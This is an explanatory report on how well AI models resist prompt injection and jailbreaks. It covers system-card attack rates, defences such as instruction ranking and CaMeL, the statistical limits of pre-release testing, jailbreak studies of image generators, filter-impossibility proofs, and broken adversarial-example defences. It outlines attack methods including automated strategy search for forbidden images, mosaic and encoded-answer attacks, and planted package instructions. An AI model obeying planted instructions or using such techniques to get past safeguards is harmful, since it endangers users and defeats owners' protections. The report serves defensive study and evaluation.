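Some model owners now publish results from prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks at release. Anthropic publishes the most detail. A VentureBeat comparison in spring 2026 found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks and Google gave no injection results.

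The figures for Anthropic's models come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from a VentureBeat report on Opus 4.6.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, 63% with 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
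| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |

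Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but failed to resist most in another, so a single score can mislead a buyer. The drop in the attack success rate from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, because both models were given the same test.

Safeguards outside the model account for part of the improvement in browsing. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) that few attacks typed into the chat succeeded in OpenAI's tests, but more did when they arrived through tools and outside content. The 2025 competition showed the same pattern.

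### Training models to rank instructions by source

One response is to train the model to weigh instructions by their source. The owner's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then anything in documents, emails or web pages. The training includes conversations in which a document contradicts the user, and rewards the model for following the user. With enough of this training, Nora's model should treat the planted sentence as part of the email's contents and keep looking for the date.

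The method limits users little, because the agent can still attempt any task. Its success also seems to depend on how well the owner applies it. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's resistance depended more on its family and training than on its general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

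An owner can also state the ranking in the prompt, without any training. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the target to prefer its main task when later text contradicted it. Across six situations, this cut successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. Forged review scores went from succeeding in 13 of 45 battles to none, but password leaks stayed at 18 of 45.

A ranking helps when the attacker pretends to have authority, but some attacks work without claiming any. In one battle, Opus refused to reveal the password but then printed it while explaining a technical point about how to write it. Whether the ranking comes from training or a prompt, it only makes the model less likely to obey planted text.

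### Letting software choose the actions

The other response is to assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text and to design the surrounding software so that obeying it does no harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this by making the plan before the agent reads anything. One model sees only Nora's request and writes a short program:

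1. Find the email about the village fair.
2. Extract the date from it.
3. Add an event called "Village fair" to the calendar on that date.

A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. The planted sentence may fool this model, but the program has no step that opens Nora's notes or sends an email, and the model can't add one, so the recipe stays in the notes.

An attacker can still interfere with a plan whose steps are fixed in advance if one of them uses information from an untrusted source. Suppose Nora asks the agent to send her recipe to the competition organiser, whose address is in the email. The rival could have put their own address there instead. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before each action (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). A rule might forbid sending private notes to an address taken from an outside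 email unless Nora confirms it.

CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes, but it can't verify the information the agent reads. The rival can still lie about the date, and the agent will put the wrong date in the calendar.

The main drawback is that the agent can no longer do some tasks. If Nora says "Do whatever the committee's email asks", the first model can't write a plan, because the steps depend on an email it isn't allowed to see. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence built into the surrounding software, on AgentDojo tasks. With no defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of tasks and one set of attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time. Under one of the two defences, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, but the model completed 28.1% of tasks, less than half as many as without the defence. The drop in completed tasks varied widely between models.

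Developers can recover some of the lost tasks by specifying the format of each tool's output in advance, because the first model has to write instructions for handling that output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents under CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks only after the researchers added these formats to the tools' descriptions. They consider this a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

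CaMeL also takes more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text on the median AgentDojo task. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended the design to these agents. On 17 tasks, the models produced about 456,000 word fragments with CaMeL, compared with 13,000 without it.

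An owner can protect users more easily by removing one of the three dangerous conditions. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing connections through which ChatGPT could leak data. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers. Willison welcomed the feature because fixed rules enforce the limits, rather than a model that an attacker could persuade. He also inferred from it that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security recommended Lockdown Mode for people at higher risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

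### Can the model itself solve the problem?

Anthropic's recent results are the best evidence that agents can resist these attacks. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its programming agent, in "auto mode", in which the software decides whether to allow an action without asking the user each time. In July 2026, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's current models. An Anthropic employee described the result as "defeating the lethal trifecta".

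Asking the user to approve each action is also less safe than it sounds. Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous action into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions. The test used dangerous commands in general rather than prompt injections, but it shows how little protection a tired user's approval provides.

Willison wants independent confirmation. He suggests that a malicious software package could include ordinary-looking instructions for running its tests, with one step that fetches a second package that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode would catch this. He also argues that a 99% success rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. An email costs almost nothing to send, and an attack that works on one agent in a thousand would succeed about ten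 times if 10,000 agents read it. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Shkolnikov raises the more basic objection that a model that reads instructions and data in one stream can't be guaranteed to keep them apart.

The published tests can't settle this. Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. The Claude Code test measured a model together with the checks around it, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform without them.

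Shkolnikov's system combines both approaches. Ordinary code decides which actions the agent may take, and he offers a proof that untrusted text can't change that decision. To protect the wording of the answers, the model first strips commands out of untrusted text. Combining this step with labels that show how far to trust each source raised the share of attacks resisted on one open model from 27% to 94%, or to 87% when the attacker adapted. The proof covers only the actions, and it assumes that the code and the labels are secure.

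Software of this kind is safer for actions the user can specify in advance, such as paying a bill or sending a private file. It can't help much when the user wants the agent to read a message and decide what to do about it, because the untrusted text is then supposed to influence the action, and only the model can judge whether a request is reasonable or hostile. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and advises developers to build agents for narrower jobs.

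## Why does testing before release not find every weakness?

Before releasing a model, its owner can test it only for a limited time and with a limited number of attempts, whereas attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is in use. The owner therefore can't be sure how well the model resists attack, even if every attack in the tests fails. This was true of an agent tested for resistance to prompt injection, although no attack succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios.

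### What owners do before release

Owners usually begin by sending a fixed set of forbidden requests to each new version of a model, so they can compare it with the last. OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* describes such tests for an image generator from 2023. OpenAI found that early versions sometimes produced nudity in a medical context, for example, and used such cases to improve the system. Owners also run automated attacks and hire red-teamers from specialist firms.

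Some model owners also let government evaluators test their systems. Xander Davies said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had spent two years working with most of the leading laboratories to attack their safeguards. The team had recently worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its safety classifiers, and had helped both companies block a number of attacks. But the owner decides how much time evaluators have and how much of the system they can see.

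Denis Shilov, who founded the AI security firm White Circle, complains in Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) that the laboratories evaluate their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards. He wants governments to require independent tests, and his company might well profit from such a rule. Independent testers would face the same problem of numbers as the owners.

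### More inputs than anyone can try

Suppose a reader uses a 15-word question to ask the publisher's chatbot who the murderer is, and there are three ways to put each word. That gives 3^15, or about 14 million, wordings. If the reader can also choose among 10 languages, 20 role-plays and 10 encodings, there are about 29 billion versions. A tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 11 months to try them all. Testing other questions, other novels and conversations with more than one turn would take even longer.

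Testers have to pick a sample of possible inputs, and they can easily miss a whole kind. A filter for nude images may work well on the usual examples but miss one nude person in a group of dressed people. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* describes a set of 36,000 sexual images that researchers generated with varied contexts. Classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of them.

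Harmful instructions can also arrive in an unexpected form. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026), researchers gave image editors such instructions as part of a picture instead of as text. This worked up to 80.9% of the time on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) criticizes many evaluations for covering only one type of input or one threat model.

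Some failures don't start from a harmful request. In 2026 the British security firm Mindgard slightly altered a joke prompt that had been widely shared online. The prompt did not specify any subject, but ChatGPT responded with gory and sexualised pictures, according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report on MyJoyOnline. A tester working through a list of forbidden subjects would have had no reason to try that prompt.

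### The rule of three

Testers can't try everything, but a clean result on a random sample does limit how often a model can be failing. Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from those that users will really send, and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate the tester can't rule out is the one for which

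(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives the figure of about 2.3% for the 129 browsing scenarios, since 3/129 is 0.023.

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over a billion uses. The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. Most test sets are much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. After 1,000 queries without a failure, there could still be 3 million failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one failure in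 a billion, a tester would need 3 billion tests without a failure.

Even this limit applies only to users who resemble the sample, and attackers don't pick requests at random. If one request in 10 million gets past the safeguards, ordinary users would send such a request about 100 times in a billion uses. An attacker who finds one, perhaps by trying thousands of variations as in best-of-N jailbreaking, can reuse it every time and share it with others. Outsiders can therefore bypass a newly tested model's safeguards quickly, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

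### Failures that the judge misses

The rule of three also assumes that the tester notices every failure. In large tests, a program usually judges the results, and some of these programs do so poorly.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) checked several judges, the programs that researchers had used to flag violations in attacks on image generators. The team, from White Circle, labelled about 1,300 generated images and compared the judges' results with these labels. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, caught only 8% of the violations among the DALL·E 3 images. Another judge, InternVL2, caught 79%, but about two-thirds of the images it flagged were not violations. The best judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed written criteria, caught 70%, and 67% of the images it flagged were violations. The human labels were imperfect too, since the people labelling nudity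 agreed with one another only moderately well.

If a judge notices a share s of all failures, a clean run limits the product s · p instead of p, and the rule becomes

p ≈ 3/(s · n).

If a judge detects 8% of failures, n tests with no detected failures put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 37.5/n. So 100,000 clean tests would be compatible with up to 375,000 failures in a billion uses.

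An inaccurate judge can also make a model look less safe than it is. RPG-RT, an earlier automated attack, seemed to succeed on 17 of 33 prompts against DALL·E 3 with NudeNet as the judge. When Kharlapenko and colleagues judged the same run with Gemini, they found only three violations in 990 attempts.

### Strong on some topics, weak on others

Owners put most effort into preventing the misuse they consider most dangerous. Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. On one model, the team took about five hours to find one for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics.

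News about jailbreaks can seem contradictory because an owner may truthfully report that a model resists requests about biological weapons, and within hours people may post toxic answers they got from it on other subjects. Davies also found large differences between owners. His team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. He calls time a rough measure, and it depends on his team's skill and the attacks they already know.

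An owner can reasonably guard more carefully against biological weapons than against insults, but a buyer who sees only the results for the best-protected topic will overestimate how well the model resists attack in general.

Ordinary safety scores can also mislead, because many come from tests in which nobody tries to bypass the safeguards. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 language models with 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm. It compared the share of acceptable answers to plain requests with the share under attack, and called the difference the "Resilience Gap". A model that drops from 80% to 60% would have a gap of 20 percentage points.

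All 39 models scored lower on safety under attack than without it, and 35 fell far enough to get a lower grade. The average safety score fell by 19.81%. For five models that read images as well as text, it fell by 25.27%. The attacks included role-play, misdirection, encodings and language switching.

These figures come from a trial version of the benchmark, which used only English and a single message per attack. MLCommons did not name the models, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between them. The automatic judge wrongly passed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones, and MLCommons considers it too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. At those error rates, a model that gave 10 harmful answers in 100 would appear to have given about 35.

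The gap's existence is more certain than its size, because the same judge scored both tests. If the judge's error rates were the same in both, its mistakes would have hidden some of the damage from attacks, and the measured gap would be only about half the true one.

### New versions, settings and tools

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Owners often change their systems, and a new version can be easier to attack than the old one.

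*RISE*, a preprint White Circle published in September 2026, provides a recent example. Kharlapenko and colleagues attacked image generators through their public programming interfaces, using a version of Qwen3-32B, a freely available language model, that had been modified not to refuse requests. The model wrote general strategies for phrasing requests, used each strategy to write many prompts, and revised the strategies according to how a judge scored the resulting images. After 2,500 images, the researchers kept the five best strategies and used them to make another 1,500.

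The researchers sent each prompt three times and counted it as a success if at least one image was a clear violation. The main test was for nudity, which all the model owners prohibit. People checked the images the judge had flagged, because about half the prompts it had counted as successes were not.

OpenAI and Google released newer image models after these tests. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that White Circle tested those too and found them clearly easier to bypass. EURweb published the study's figures.

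| Owner | Older model | Success rate | Newer model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |

The rate more than doubled for both companies. The much older DALL·E 3 had a rate of 13.3%, which many news reports gave as 13%. GPT-Image-2.5-Flare still resisted better than DALL·E 3, so newer models are not always weaker.

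The comparison has some uncertainty. At three images per prompt, 1,500 images come from about 500 prompts, so the 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 represents only about 16 successes. If White Circle used as many prompts on the newer models, random variation in the prompts is unlikely to explain both increases. But the rate also depends on which strategies the search found, and a lucky search could make one model look weaker than another. Repeating the whole search several times on each model would help show whether luck explains the differences.

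White Circle offers two possible explanations, neither proven. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or their owners may have put more work into new abilities than into safeguards. OpenAI did add safeguards to the newer model, building on the same foundations as the previous version's, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. If the first explanation is right, safeguards that were adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor.

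The results are already going out of date. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* reports that OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. Somebody will have to test it separately to find out whether it is easier or harder to bypass.

An owner can change how well a system resists attack without releasing a new model. Kharlapenko and colleagues built a local test system in which they could change the strictness of the filter without changing the image generator. Two earlier automated attacks succeeded with 8.3% and 13.0% of images at a loose setting, and with none at a strict setting. OpenAI lets developers choose between two moderation levels for its GPT-Image models, and the lower level is much more permissive. The 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 applies only to the stricter level, which is the default.

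New tools can also create weaknesses after a model has been tested. A language model often makes mistakes when it encodes a long answer, which limits attacks that rely on encoded answers. Tests of the model alone would miss the weakness that appears if its owner later connects it to a program that runs code, because the model can then encode the answer without mistakes.

### What the theorems about filters prove

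Two groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can reliably stop every harmful request or answer. Under those assumptions, owners cannot rely on a filter to fully make up for gaps in their testing.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter that judges text by its meaning can't identify every harmful program a chatbot might read or write. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard on real computers too.

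Their other main result applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that:

- the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes,
- the user can decode the answer,
- the filter sees the answer but does not know which code the user has, if any.

A forbidden message is still harmful when the model encodes it for someone who can decode it. Suppose the detective chatbot replies, "The roses are lovely in May." There is some code in which this sentence stands for the murderer's name. A filter that must never let a forbidden message through would have to block the sentence, because the reader might be using that code. The same is true of every other sentence, so the filter would have to block everything.

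This proves that a perfect filter on answers is impossible under these assumptions, but imperfect filters may still be useful. Real models can't apply every code correctly. The attacker also has to explain the code to the chatbot, and a filter on requests might detect that. An attacker who doesn't know the answer in advance can't design a code that turns it into a harmless-looking sentence. Most practical codes produce obvious gibberish, which an owner could choose to block, though this would also block some harmless answers.

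Attackers can also avoid codes by asking for harmless pieces of a forbidden answer, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Suppose the detective chatbot may confirm that a suspect is innocent, and the novel has seven suspects. A reader who asks about six of them in separate conversations can identify the murderer, although no single answer breaks the rule. To prevent this, a filter would have to account for everything the reader already knows. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that owners should treat misuse as a security problem and also use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

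*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that check requests using much less computation than the model. This restriction is natural because an owner with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. The paper's main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a long series of calculations to open.

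Suppose an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve. A filter that has to decide within one second can't read the request, but a model that computes for ten seconds can, and may then carry it out. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

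A similar result holds for filters that check answers, even if the filter computes for longer than the model. The proof again constructs a special model, along with a special standard of what counts as harmful. The result does not apply if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

The main objection to these proofs is that they apply to some possible model, not to every model. Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason to take the proofs seriously, but an owner can't tell from them whether the filter on a particular chatbot can be beaten, or how hard that would be.

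The two papers rule out a general guarantee that a fast filter, added to any model without examining the model's internals, will make further testing unnecessary. MLCommons quotes a draft international standard on AI, which acknowledges that nobody can prevent jailbreaks completely, though owners can reduce how often they happen and how much harm they do.

### What owners do catch

Testing is worth doing even if it misses some weaknesses. Davies's team has broken every model it has tested, but two models released six months apart took very different amounts of time. The team got past the earlier model's safeguards in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, while the later model took more than seven hours. Davies attributes improvements like this mainly to deliberate effort, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and only slightly to models becoming more capable.

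White Circle's results also show that owners can stop known attacks. Three published attacks worked on 92–100% of prompts when Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated them on the local image generators they were designed for, but none produced a confirmed violation on DALL·E 3. The team also tried 2,048 prompts published by other researchers. By automatic scoring, about 0.8% worked on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. The team could not reproduce every earlier method exactly, and owners may have fixed some of the weaknesses only after release. Even so, someone who copies a published attack is much less likely to succeed than someone who can develop a new one.

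### Forecasting rare failures

Owners can also learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each request was to succeed. A model chooses its words partly at random, so one refused request might have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and another a one-in-a-billion chance. A test normally records only whether the model failed, which makes both refusals look equally safe. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

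For each test query, they measure the probability that the model will give a harmful answer. They can calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for that answer to appear. They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases. Their forecasts assume that

−log(highest probability among n queries) ≈ C · n^(−b),

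which has the same form as the formulas for many-shot and best-of-N attacks. The researchers estimate C and b from the ten most dangerous queries in the test and then extend the curve to a larger n.

As an invented example, suppose the negative natural logarithm of the most dangerous query's failure probability is 12 for a set of 100 queries and 8 for 1,000. The probability for 1,000 queries is then about 0.03%, so a tester who ran each query once would probably see no failure. If every tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm by 1.5, it falls to about 5.3 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.5%, and to about 3.6 for 100,000, a probability of nearly 3%. The owner can see this risk growing before any failure occurs.

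Jones and colleagues tested the method with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and versions of both without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some must have been wrong by factors in the thousands to produce that average. Errors that large matter less when both the forecast and the true probability are tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve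 to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they could lead an owner to release an unsafe model. Jones and colleagues' method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The forecast is accurate enough to help an owner decide where to look harder before release, but not to certify that a model is safe. It depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky test set can skew it. It also relies on users sending the same kinds of query as the testers did and on attackers not adapting. It can show an owner that the next 90,000 questions of a familiar kind probably include a dangerous one, but it can't predict a new kind of attack, such as Mindgard's altered joke.

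## Why have so many published defences failed?

Since 2016 researchers have published many defences against adversarial attacks, often with results showing that they stopped nearly every attack. When other researchers examined these defences closely, they broke most of them. The designers had usually tested against existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about a defence can build a new attack for it. Testing a defence against these adaptive attacks is called adaptive evaluation.

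### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was one of the first defences to look strong. The developer trains one network, records the probabilities it gives to every label for each training image, and trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities instead of the original labels. The designers hoped this would remove the blind spots where adversarial examples seemed to lie. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which the original tests had not covered.

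The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the network was as vulnerable as before and that distillation had only made the attacks' calculations fail. A classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities, and distillation makes the raw scores much larger. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 5 points. Its probability is 99.3%, and a small change to the image shifts that figure measurably. If the lead is 100 points, the probability differs from 1 by about 4 × 10^−44, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

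Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the wrong label they had chosen for 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attacks, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, succeeded on every image, with or without distillation.

Combining weak defences did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes adaptive attacks on several combinations, including a group of detectors working together. The attacks beat all of them with small changes to the inputs, and the combinations were not much harder to beat than their parts.

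### Defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all said to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, and the researchers got past six of these completely and the seventh partly.

For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before the network sees the image. Moving a pixel from level 101 to 102 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the network behind the rounding is still fragile, and moving a pixel from 104 to 106 changes its input from 100 to 110. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the defence as usual but calculated the gradient as if a smoother step had replaced the rounding. This gradient was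 slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough over many steps.

Other defences resized or altered each image at random, so the gradient differed every time. The researchers averaged the gradient over many random versions of the image, much as the designers of the stop sign stickers had averaged over many photographs.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
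|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from patches of clean ones | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

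The designers' own results sometimes suggested that their test attacks were faulty. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. The white-box attack on thermometer encoding with adversarial training left accuracy at 80%, but a black-box attack, using images altered to fool a different model, reduced it to 67%. The white-box attack must have been failing for a technical reason. Other signs of a faulty attack are a single large step working better than many small ones, and the attack still failing when it may change the image without limit.

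### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Designers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and got past every one, although almost all of the defences had passed such tests.

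One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which signals are kept, so the gradient changes abruptly. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image. Adversarial training alone does far better, so the added defence made the network weaker.

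Another, "The Odds are Odd", adds noise to an image and measures how much the network's scores change, because they usually change more for adversarial examples. It reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks. Its designers had tried an adaptive attack, but it made the network unusually confident in the wrong label, which made the attack detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Once they also adjusted the attack for the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images, though it wrongly flagged some ordinary ones.

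These attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and used only known techniques. Many designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They contacted all the designers, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

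### Adversarial training

One of the two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not fault at ICLR 2018 was adversarial training, and the other was a close variant. Ordinary training looks for the weights w that make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training instead looks for the weights that

minimise the average of [ maximum over d of L_w(x + d, y) ], with every d_i between −e and +e.

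The developer first holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to find the change to each training image that most increases the model's loss. The developer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats both stages throughout training. With seven attack steps per image, this takes about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

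The result of adversarial training depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Thermometer encoding did badly even with adversarial training because the training used a weak attack, so the network learned to resist that attack but not a stronger one.

The method also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, since a network trained on the worst case can't rely on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, lists both ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy, the share of test images labelled correctly under attack. In April 2026, the top model for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, had an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66% against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. For CIFAR-10, which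 has only ten classes and is easier, the best robust accuracy in a ranking from about 2024 that Carlini reproduced on his website was 71.07%, with 93.27% on ordinary images.

Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2018, so there has been real progress. But the top model in the 2024 ranking used 50 million extra synthetic training images, and barely visible changes still turned its correct labels into wrong ones on about 22% of the test images. Adversarial training also gives only limited protection against kinds of change that the developer left out of training.

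RobustBench tests models with a standard set of attacks but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which can change the rankings. The second-placed CIFAR-100 model scored 44.78% against the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but 42.25% against an attack adapted to it.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Randomised smoothing does provide a proof, for changes to the input up to a certain size. The method in Cohen and colleagues (2019) makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

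Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the top label to a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. No change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (z(p_A) − z(p_B))

can then alter the answer. R is called the certified radius, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

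With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two z values are 2.326 and −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The formula works because a change of size r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the top label's z value by r/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The gap of 4.652 therefore cannot close until 2r/σ reaches 4.652, at r = 1.16.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a large picture. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of about 5 levels per value, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, less than one level. More noise can increase the radius, but only if the network can still recognise the pictures, and noise of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white. The owner also has to classify many noisy copies to estimate the two probabilities, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not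 certainty. The guarantee covers only whether the label can change, so the original label may still be wrong.

### Why these methods do not carry over to language

Both methods depend on a limit to how much the attacker can change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that attacks on language models have no such limit, because any text might lead to a forbidden answer. A reader of detective novels can change every word of a question about the murderer, so a guarantee that covers three changed words would be no use. Random noise is also a problem, since replacing words at random soon changes what the user asked.

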